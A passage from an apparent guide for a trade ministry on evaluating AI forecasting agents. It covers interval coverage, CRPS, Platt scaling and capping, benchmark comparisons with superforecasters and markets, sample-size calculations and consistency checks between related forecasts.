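Some of the ministry's questions have numerical answers, such as the tariff rate in force next October. For these, a useful forecast gives a range of possible values with probabilities. *LEAP*, for example, has the agent report a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. The outcome should fall below the 10th percentile one time in ten and above the 90th one time in ten, so these two values form an 80% interval.

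Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the agent's forecast intervals. If the agent gives 80% intervals for 50 tariff rates and 34 outcomes fall inside them, coverage is 68%. The 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 54% to 79%, so the agent's intervals are probably too narrow. The tester should also count the misses on each side. If all 16 outcomes that missed were above their intervals, the agent underestimates how high tariffs go, and widening the intervals would be the wrong fix.

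Coverage is easy to satisfy with useless forecasts. An agent could give an absurdly wide range for eight quantities in every ten and an absurdly narrow one for the other two, and it would reach 80%. A proper score for the whole forecast avoids this. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less, and y the actual outcome:

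CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

The term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at or above the outcome y, and 0 otherwise. For each value of x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will the outcome be x or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible values of x.

Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that the steel tariff stays at 10%, a 30% chance that it rises to 15%, and a 10% chance that it rises to 25%. The tariff then rises to 15%. Between 10 and 15, the forecast's cumulative probability, F, is 0.6, and a perfect forecast would have put it at 0, so this range contributes 0.6² × 5 = 1.8. Between 15 and 25, F is 0.9, and a perfect forecast would have put it at 1, so this range contributes (0.9 − 1)² × 10 = 0.1. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the sum, 1.9 percentage points.

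For a forecast of a single number, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 10% that misses by 5 percentage points scores 5. Testers can therefore use it to compare agents that give full ranges with officials who give one figure. The score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so before averaging scores for tariff rates and export volumes, the tester has to divide each score by that of a reference forecast for the same quantity.

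If an agent supplies only three percentiles, it has not given a complete F, but the tester can score each percentile directly with the quantile loss. For a 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 times the distance to an outcome above it, or 0.1 times the distance to an outcome below it. If the agent put the tariff's 90th percentile at 20%, a tariff of 25% gives a loss of 4.5 and a tariff of 15% gives a loss of 0.5.

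### Correcting the probabilities

Because the ministry's agent is overconfident in a regular way, a formula can correct much of the error. The most common method is Platt scaling:

corrected p = σ(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The term ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. Values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it. The term b moves all the forecasts up or down. The values used for a and b are the ones that give the best log score on a set of past forecasts.

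On the ministry's 200 forecasts, the best fit is roughly a = 0.60 and b = −0.36. It changes 10% to 16%, 60% to 47% and 90% to 72%, and leaves 30% unchanged. The Brier score falls from 0.194 to 0.185, which removes nearly all of the calibration error. Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order and gives events with the same stated probability the same correction, so it does not improve discrimination.

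The 0.185 is too favourable because the same 200 outcomes were used to fit the correction and to test it. A fair test fits the correction on one set of questions and scores it on another. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, split their data by date. They trained their correction on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025, chose its settings on 1,917 that resolved from April to July, and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. Splitting by date matches real use, where a correction fitted to past events is applied to new ones.

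With only 200 questions, a tester can use the leave-one-out method: fit the correction on 199 questions, apply it to the remaining one, and repeat for every question. If several questions depend on one event, such as an election, the tester should leave them all out together. Otherwise the correction may be fitted on the same outcome it is tested on.

**How much it gains.** In two quarterly tournaments for forecasting bots on Metaculus, Platt scaling improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Alur and colleagues had a smaller gain, and their results show how much depends on where the correction comes from:

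| Correction applied to the Bridgewater agent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark (leave-one-out) | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Platt scaling with a fixed a of √3, about 1.73 | 0.1076 |

Fitting on a different set of questions roughly halved the benefit. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve, lost almost all of its benefit, scoring 0.1097 when fitted on the same benchmark and 0.1134 when fitted on other questions.

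The fixed value of √3 worked well for an agent that hedged. It would turn a 90% forecast from the ministry's overconfident agent into 98% and worsen the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.212. Because a supplier's correction is part of the product, the ministry should test the corrected forecasts on its own questions rather than assume the same setting will work.

**One correction per type of question.** A single correction can also damage forecasts that were fine. The ministry's formula turns every 1% into 4%, including on questions where 1% was right. Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), deals with this by adding an offset for each source of questions. BLF keeps a running probability with written evidence for and against, revises it after each search, and averages five runs. The final correction is:

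corrected p = σ(a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b + δ_s)

Here δ_s is the offset for source s. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so the correction for a source with few questions stays close to the common one. The ministry could use one offset for anti-dumping cases and another for sudden policy changes.

Murphy tested recalibration in a backtest with 400 questions from ForecastBench. It greatly improved a simple version of the system, in which a model without search or tools received market prices and base rates as a starting point. On the questions drawn from statistical databases, this version's Brier Index rose from 51.9 to 56.9, equivalent to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.231 to 0.186. The full agent's overall index rose only from 73.4 to 73.8, a difference that could be chance. That result was the same with the common and the per-source correction, although Murphy writes that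 the per-source version does better in every setting. A well-built agent may already be calibrated well enough that recalibration adds little.

Dai and colleagues use a small language model that reads both the question and the agent's forecast before correcting the forecast. Their method also learns from how much human forecasters disagreed, and it estimates its own uncertainty. This estimate predicted forecasting errors better than the confidence that the original models stated in words. The ministry should therefore give little weight to the phrase "high confidence" in a brief until it has checked how often past forecasts described that way were correct.

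**Capping.** A cap limits extreme forecasts, for example by changing anything above 98% to 98% and anything below 2% to 2%. This reduces the harm from an occasional blunder, such as misreading a unit or relying on an old news story. Of the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% used a cap. Those bots tended to finish higher than the other winners, but a correlation among winners cannot show that the cap was the reason.

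The benefit of capping an agent's probabilities depends on the scoring rule. If an agent gives a probability of 99.9% and is wrong, a 98% cap improves the Brier score for that question only from 0.998 to 0.960, but it improves the log score from 6.9 to 3.9. When the agent is right, the cap worsens the log score by about 0.02. The cap therefore improves the average log score of the agent's 99.9% forecasts if more than about one in 160 of them is wrong. For rare events, capping does more harm than the score suggests, because a 2% floor makes a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-fifty risk look identical to the reader.

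### Where agents are miscalibrated

Published findings differ on whether models' forecasts are too cautious or too confident. Alur and colleagues found that their Bridgewater agent hedged towards 50%, whereas Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models were overconfident. Differences in design may explain part of this. The Bridgewater agent could search and averaged ten runs, which moderates the most extreme forecasts. The overconfident results often come from single answers by models without search.

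*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models without search on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a benchmark Nel built from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The best calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an expected calibration error of 0.12 and showed the same pattern as the ministry's agent. Events it gave an average probability of 5% happened 19% of the time, and events it gave an average of 95% happened 70% of the time.

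The paper claims that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, based on an expected calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its longest reasoning setting. That figure is probably wrong. Nel asked each model for a yes or no and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a confidence above 50% on 299 of 300 questions, yet 65.3% of its answers were right even though only 40% of the events happened. It must have answered "no" to many questions and given its confidence in that "no". The calibration table treats these figures as probabilities of "yes" and lists the model as right 33.7% of the time in its most confident group. Elsewhere the paper reports that the model was wrong in 27.7% of cases when its confidence exceeded 90%, so it was right in about 72%.

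Average confidence in the model's own answer is less affected by this mix-up, and Nel reports it for all five:

| Model | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

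On this measure all five models were overconfident, although Claude's gap is within the margin of error of about five points. The three models with the largest gaps are those Nel lists as enhanced for reasoning, but they come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Anyone reading a supplier's calibration plot should check whether the horizontal axis shows the probability of the event or confidence in the answer given.

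**Length of reasoning and number of steps.** A better test varies the amount of reasoning and keeps the model the same. Murphy did this with BLF and found no significant difference in accuracy between medium and high reasoning settings. Long runs may still create other problems. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and compared their stated confidence with their eventual success. Overconfidence appeared late in the runs, and pooling all the steps hid it. The models were completing tasks rather than forecasting events, so for forecasting agents the finding is only a reason to examine long runs separately.

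**Time to resolution.** *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five moments between opening and closing, with and without web search, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. It measured Brier skill relative to the market price at the same moment, which cannot separate poor calibration from poor discrimination. Just after opening, four of the ten models with search beat the market, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167. Just before closing, all ten were far behind the market, and Claude scored −0.829.

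Market prices become very accurate near the end, so a small difference in score then produces a large negative skill, even if the agents have not become worse at forecasting. For example, if the market scores 0.020 and an agent 0.037, the difference of 0.017 gives the agent a skill of −0.85. The result does still suggest that agents are less certain than the evidence allows when a question is nearly settled. Every model did much worse than the market when its price was below 10% or above 90%, while seven of the ten beat it when the price was between 40% and 60%. TimeSeek offers little guidance for the ministry's year-ahead questions, because half of its markets lasted 89 days or less.

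**Topic.** In TimeSeek, Claude with search did better than the prediction market on sport (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163) but worse on politics (−0.379) and financial markets (−0.609). All ten models trailed the prediction market on politics and financial markets. TimeSeek rests on only 30 prediction markets per topic and gives no margins of error. KalshiBench has even fewer questions on some topics, including just four on economics. A trade ministry cannot use either benchmark to judge how well an agent will forecast tariffs.

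According to Murphy, BLF's uncorrected forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a statistical database that supplied questions about temperatures. The same agent can therefore need opposite corrections on different types of question.

**Tool use.** Web search improved the overall skill of all ten models in TimeSeek, but it made results worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and moment. Search helped every model on macroeconomics but hurt seven of the ten on politics. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell far behind it with search (−0.484). The agents' searches relied on date filters of the kind that El Lahib and colleagues found unreliable, so the gains may include some leakage, though leakage would not explain the losses.

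More searching did not mean better forecasts either. Claude's skill was −0.811 when it made one to three searches, +0.109 with four to seven, and −0.115 with 13 or more. But Claude chose how often to search and may have searched most on the hardest questions, so limiting it to seven searches might not help.

Murphy found a similar pattern with other tools. Without its data tools, such as access to price histories, BLF made worse forecasts on database questions and slightly better ones on prediction-market questions. Murphy switched off web search for the temperature questions because the search results outweighed the statistical record. For the ministry, this means testing the agent with the exact tools officials will use and reporting results on political questions separately.

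### What an average hides

Opposite errors can cancel within a single point on the calibration plot. Suppose 15 of the ministry's 90% forecasts were about routine renewals of existing duties, and 14 of those renewals happened. The other 15 were about sudden policy changes, and 7 happened. The combined share is the 70% in the table, but the agent is well calibrated on renewals (93%) and badly overconfident on policy changes (47%). Applying the same correction to both groups would change their forecasts to 72%, which is too low for renewals and too high for policy changes. This is why the analysis plan should name the subgroups and include a plot for each, even though the intervals will be wide.

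The problem is greatest for rare events with large consequences. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether armed conflict in a country will rise tenfold. Murphy notes that forecasting 0% for all of them is nearly optimal, because such a rise almost never happens. But a program that did this would miss every escalation a foreign ministry would want to know about.

A useful warning can have little effect on an agent's score under the usual measures. Suppose two agents answer 1,000 questions about whether a severe trade disruption will happen, and 10 of the disruptions do. The first agent gives a probability of 1% every time. The second gives 20% in 40 cases, which include 8 of the 10 disruptions, and 0.2% in the other 960.

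| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions given a 20% warning | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | almost 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0084 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.034 |

Both agents are calibrated. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0015, which would be too small to notice in an average with ordinary questions, but the second agent's log score is about 40% lower. Neither score measures the harm from a missed disruption, which the ministry has to weigh when it decides whether to use an agent.

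Small probabilities are also very hard to verify. If the agent assigns a 1% probability to each of 200 events and none of them happens, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 1.5%, so the forecasts could be right or ten times too high. Telling which would take thousands of comparable questions, and no trade ministry has that many. A ministry can instead list every event that happened after the agent gave it a probability below 5%, read the evidence available on the forecast date, and record whether the agent missed that evidence, found it and dismissed it, or had none to find.

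## Comparing the agent with people, markets and simple rules

The ministry's agent scored 0.194 on its 200 trade questions. Whether that is good enough depends on what officials would use instead: a rule of thumb, a market price, their own specialists or a firm of professional forecasters.

### What each comparison answers

| Comparison | What it tells the ministry | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
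| Base rate | Whether the agent adds anything to the frequency of similar past events | A broad definition of "similar" makes the base rate easy to beat |
| Last value | Whether the agent can predict change | It is hard to beat in quiet periods and easy to beat in turbulent ones |
| Market price | Whether the agent knows something that traders do not | Few people trade on obscure questions, and the agent may have seen the price |
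| General public | Whether the agent beats ordinary readers of the news | The median of a crowd is much better than its typical member |
| Expert panel | Whether the agent could replace the specialists whom officials now consult | Specialists may have little practice in stating probabilities |
| Superforecasters | Whether the agent matches the best human forecasters | Their accuracy depends on how long they have and whether they work together |
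| People working with the agent | Whether officials forecast better with it than without it | The agent's own score cannot answer this, which takes a separate trial |

A base rate takes little work to calculate and can be hard to beat. The agent beats the overall base rate of 34%, which scores 0.224. But suppose 50 of the questions asked whether an existing duty would be renewed, and 40 of those renewals happened, while only 28 of the other 150 events did. A clerk who knew these two rates from past years and read no news would answer 80% to the renewal questions and 19% to the rest, which would score 0.154 and beat the agent.

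For numeric questions, the simplest rule is to forecast that the last value will not change. In the previous section's steel example, the tariff rose from 10% to 15%, and the agent's forecast had a continuous ranked probability score of 1.9, while the no-change rule would have scored 5. If the tariff had stayed at 10%, the agent would have scored 0.9 and the rule 0. Across many tariffs that each either stayed at 10% or rose to 15%, this same forecast would have a better average score than the rule only if more than 22.5% of them rose.

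People should forecast on the same date as the agents they are compared with. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts of American political events from an expert panel, the Metaculus community and three commercial AI systems, and warns that the forecasts differ in date and coverage. The experts answered only six of the main questions. So readers can use the page to see where the forecasts disagree, but not to rank the forecasters.

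### ForecastBench and the parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. It is a live test, so it avoids the leakage that could have inflated earlier claims of parity. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistical series such as share prices and conflict counts. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting platforms. Developers may give their systems any tools, and results appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission.

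In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

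"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a high p-value can mean either that two forecasters are close or that the test is too small to separate them. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. The Institute notes that many confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

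The other main caveat is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The scoring method is described in detail by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with public code that recomputes ForecastBench's market scores. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions in later rounds. To allow for differences in difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on the same questions:

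Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

The superforecasters' score minus the market's is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, so they did better than the market. The comparison with today's AI assumes the superforecasters would have the same advantage over the market on questions asked in 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Institute is comparing improving machines with a fixed human result. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. The median of 39 people's forecasts captures some of the benefit of a team, because individual errors partly cancel, but not the benefit of discussion. A ministry deciding whether to hire such a team should therefore treat ForecastBench's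 human score as a low estimate of what the team could do.

The age of the human forecasts could bias the result either way. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the adjustment overstates the superforecasters' skill, because they gained their advantage over less accurate markets. It understates their skill if discussing and updating forecasts helps more on recent questions. Only new human forecasts can settle this. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

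Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about novel events. One of the Institute's example questions is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, and anyone with climate data can estimate how likely that is. The company's remaining objection is that a system may just repeat the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

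### What an agent adds to the market price

Dominus tested this by working out what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. But ForecastBench displays a price from ten days earlier, which is less accurate by 0.0076, so a forecaster who copied it would have an index of 70.93.

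| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Displayed price, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than a forecaster who always answers 50% when they weren't shown a market price. They looked competent when they were shown one, but they would have done better by copying the price. A supplier could therefore show the ministry a respectable score from an agent whose forecasts are less accurate than the market price it was given.

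On ForecastBench's published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored the same as or worse than the market price they were shown. That count includes narrow losses that could be luck. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, but according to the post's method section, they were compared with the price on the due date, which is newer and harder to beat.

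Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but Dominus found that neither result is statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 527 tests. This correction ranks the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/527, or 0.000095, unless enough other entries also do well. The method could not have confirmed a single entry that beat the market, because it estimated p-values from 2,000 random resamples of the questions. The smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, and at least six entries would have had to reach it. "None beat the market" therefore means that no entry passed a very strict test.

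Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had named both beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it already led on largely the same questions.

An agent's forecast may be close to the market price because the agent copied it or because it independently reached the same number from the same evidence. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The ministry can get a clearer idea of whether its agent is copying by running it twice on the same questions, once with access to market prices and once without.

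An agent that loses to the market may still be worth having if its errors are different. Let D be the average squared gap between the agent's probabilities and the market's. A simple average of the two forecasts then scores:

Brier score of the average = (agent's score + market's score)/2 − D/4

If the agent scores 0.194, the market scores 0.180 and their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the mean squared difference between the forecasts, D, is 0.04. The average of the two forecasts scores 0.187 − 0.04/4 = 0.177, which is better than either alone. If the agent copies the market price, D is zero and averaging doesn't improve the score.

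ForecastBench's index is also not comparable across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Newly resolved questions had been harder for the market to predict, which raised C and lowered everyone's index.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions in the same week. Its benchmark, FutureEval, includes tournaments for forecasting agents (which it calls bots) and a team of professional forecasters selected for their record on the platform. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models could overtake these professionals by mid-2027.

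In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that ranked highest on the questions the professionals had not answered. This keeps the comparison fair, because luck on the selection questions does not carry over to the questions the professionals answered.

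Each team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bot team gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 66%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
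|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap of 0.26 points is tiny. Where the professionals gave 50% to what happened, the bots typically gave 49.9%. Together, the gap and its p-value of 0.935 imply a margin of error of about six points, so the bots could be up to six points better or worse. The p-value does not mean that there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal. The summer gap is narrower than the spring one but less certain, because the spring margin of error was only 3.6 points. The change between the two gaps could easily be chance.

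People seemed to do better in the individual rankings. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

By contrast, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to people and bots, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. People had taken the top two places in the previous Cup. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

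A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and hundreds of people enter. Suppose 200 equally skilled entrants answered 50 questions, and luck varied each entrant's Brier score on a question with a standard deviation of 0.15. The winner would typically beat the average by about 0.06 through luck alone. If 40 of the 200 were bots, a bot would win about one Cup in five without being any better than the people. The Cup also gives the most points to forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can update every forecast every day. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, even though he works with Preseen, a company that enters these contests.

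### Why these results can all be true

Much of the apparent conflict arises because "AI" can refer to either the best system or the typical one. In the summer FutureEval tournament, the team of ten leading bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. ForecastBench shows the same spread, with one or two entries near the superforecasters and most below the market. A ministry therefore can't judge the particular agent it's being offered from a claim that "AI matches top forecasters".

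In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Averaging the bots' forecasts cancels out some of their separate mistakes, so ten bots can match ten professionals even if the best individual forecasters are people. A ministry that buys one agent should look at the results for single bots.

The average also may not show who wins more often. The professionals did better than the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions and trailed by 2.51 on yes/no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, though there were few questions of each type.

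The human opponents also differed. ForecastBench used superforecasters' answers from 2024, FutureEval used a current team with time to confer, and the Cup had an open field that did not necessarily include the world's best forecasters. Beating human forecasters is also separate from beating the market. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters did better. The AI's explanations cited market-based trackers as a starting point. The central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test illustrates how an agent can depend on the market but does not measure the gap in performance.

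### How many questions a comparison needs

A fair comparison takes the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question and averages these differences. The number of questions needed depends on how much the differences vary. Let σ be their standard deviation and δ the gap that the tester wants to detect:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a gap when none exists. The value 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. If σ is 0.15 and the ministry wants to detect a Brier score gap of 0.02:

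n = (2.8 × 0.15/0.02)² = 21² = 441 questions

Detecting a gap of 0.01, half as large, would take 1,764 questions. With its 200 questions, the ministry would have a 47% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02. FutureEval has the same problem. The spring margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,600 questions instead of 99.

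**Related questions.** The formula assumes independent questions. Suppose the ministry's 200 questions come from 40 trade investigations, with five questions about each. If the score differences within an investigation have a correlation ρ of 0.3 and m is the number of questions per investigation, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 91

The ministry would need about 970 of these questions to get as much information as 441 independent ones would give. If all the questions within an investigation gave the same score difference, ρ would be 1 and the 200 questions would count as 40 independent ones.

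The outcomes of races decided on one election night are related. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the market (lower is better) across 16 races, provisionally counting Alaska as a Democratic win. Superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan better chances than the market did, and all three won. These races account for 0.011 of the 0.015 difference in scores. The superforecasters' better score may reflect skill, but it could also reflect one correct judgment about the national mood.

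Testing several agents increases the chance that one will beat a baseline by luck. If the ministry compares five agents with three baselines, it runs 15 tests. If each test has a 5% risk of a false result and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false result is 54%. The same problem affects ForecastBench, which tests many AI systems every two weeks. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster warns that, given enough attempts, some system will pass the human score by chance.

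The ministry should name its main comparison in the analysis plan. It should choose the best agent using one set of questions, then test that agent on new ones, as FutureEval does with its bot team.

### What a draw with experts leaves open

**Long horizons.** The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved between January and May. An agent that matches people over a few months may not match them over a year, because forecasters' accuracy falls at different rates as the horizon lengthens. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the newspaper that he thought people were still better than AI at forecasting years ahead,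 but that good AI forecasters had not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

**Rare events.** About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The market is right on most of these, so a cautious forecaster does well by agreeing with it. In the previous section's example of severe trade disruptions, the agent that gave useful warnings had a Brier score only 0.0015 better than the agent that gave none. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 3,400 such questions by the formula above, so the two agents could easily tie on a public leaderboard.

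Public question sets rarely match a ministry's needs, and markets often have no price for the ministry's own questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that a new benchmark for conditional questions, such as what would happen if the ministry retaliated, is still months away.

The ministry can start its own comparison now by asking three trade specialists to answer 50 of the live questions on the same forecast date as the agent, without seeing its answers. It should also record the base rate and last value for each question, and the market price where one exists. With σ at 0.15 and 50 independent questions, the ministry could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.06 or more. That is enough to identify an agent much worse than the ministry's own staff, but not to choose between two good agents.

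## Checking forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known

The ministry's steel question resolves on 1 October 2027, but officials must decide months earlier whether to prepare exporters. They can judge from the agent's record on other questions how accurate it usually is, but not whether it has made a mistake on this one. They can find some mistakes before the question resolves, because those mistakes make the agent's answers contradict one another or change from run to run.

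### The main consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether an agent's probabilities for related questions obey the rules of probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten such checks. These five suit the ministry best:

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Tariff rises: 70%. Tariff does not rise: 40% |
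| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | "The duty goes up": 14%. "The rate increases": 22% |
| Nested dates | An event is at least as likely by a later date as by an earlier one | Rise by June: 18%. Rise by December: 14% |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Steel: 30%. Aluminium: 20%. Either: 35%. Both: 5% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Investigation finds harm: 40%. Tariff rises if it does: 50%. Both: 30% |

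The tester should ask the agent each question in a separate session, as different officials would. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that one model's inconsistencies almost vanished when it answered 14 related questions in a single query. A supplier's demonstration in one long session may therefore make the agent look more consistent than it is in ordinary use.

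The questions must also have the logical relation that the check assumes. The ministry's steel question compares the duty on two dates. The partner could raise the duty in spring and reverse the rise by autumn, so forecasts of 18% for June and 14% for October would be consistent. A nested check needs questions worded "at any time before". Similarly, a check that compares a question with its opposite must pair "higher" with "the same or lower".

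A language model can write the related questions if someone checks them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had one model write the questions and another judge them. The judge rejected 1 of 1,581 negations but 35 of 404 sets of outcomes meant to cover every possibility without overlapping. The team then reviewed 50 approved groups of each type by hand and found no errors, which still allows an error rate of up to 5.8% for each type.

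### The arbitrage measure

No agent is perfectly consistent, so the tester needs a way to tell trivial inconsistencies from serious ones. Paleka and colleagues measure how serious an inconsistency is by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the agent's forecasts. In their scheme, a trader who moves the probability of an event from p to a earns ln(a/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) if it does not, with negative values counting as losses.

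Suppose the agent gives probability p to an event and q to its negation. The trader does best by moving them to a consistent pair, a and 1 − a. The total profit is then:

- If the event happens: ln(a/p) + ln(a/(1 − q)) = 2 ln a − ln(p(1 − q))
- If it does not happen: ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − a)/q) = 2 ln(1 − a) − ln((1 − p)q)

Raising a increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event does not. The guaranteed profit is therefore largest where the two are equal, which gives:

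a = √(p(1 − q)) / (√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Substituting this value into either line cancels the separate logarithms and leaves the size of the violation:

Violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 0.70 and 0.40:

√(0.70 × 0.60) + √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.6481 + 0.3464 = 0.9945

−2 ln(0.9945) = 0.011

The trader would move the probabilities to about 65% and 35% and earn 0.011 whatever the outcome. Consistent forecasts, such as 70% and 30%, have a violation of zero.

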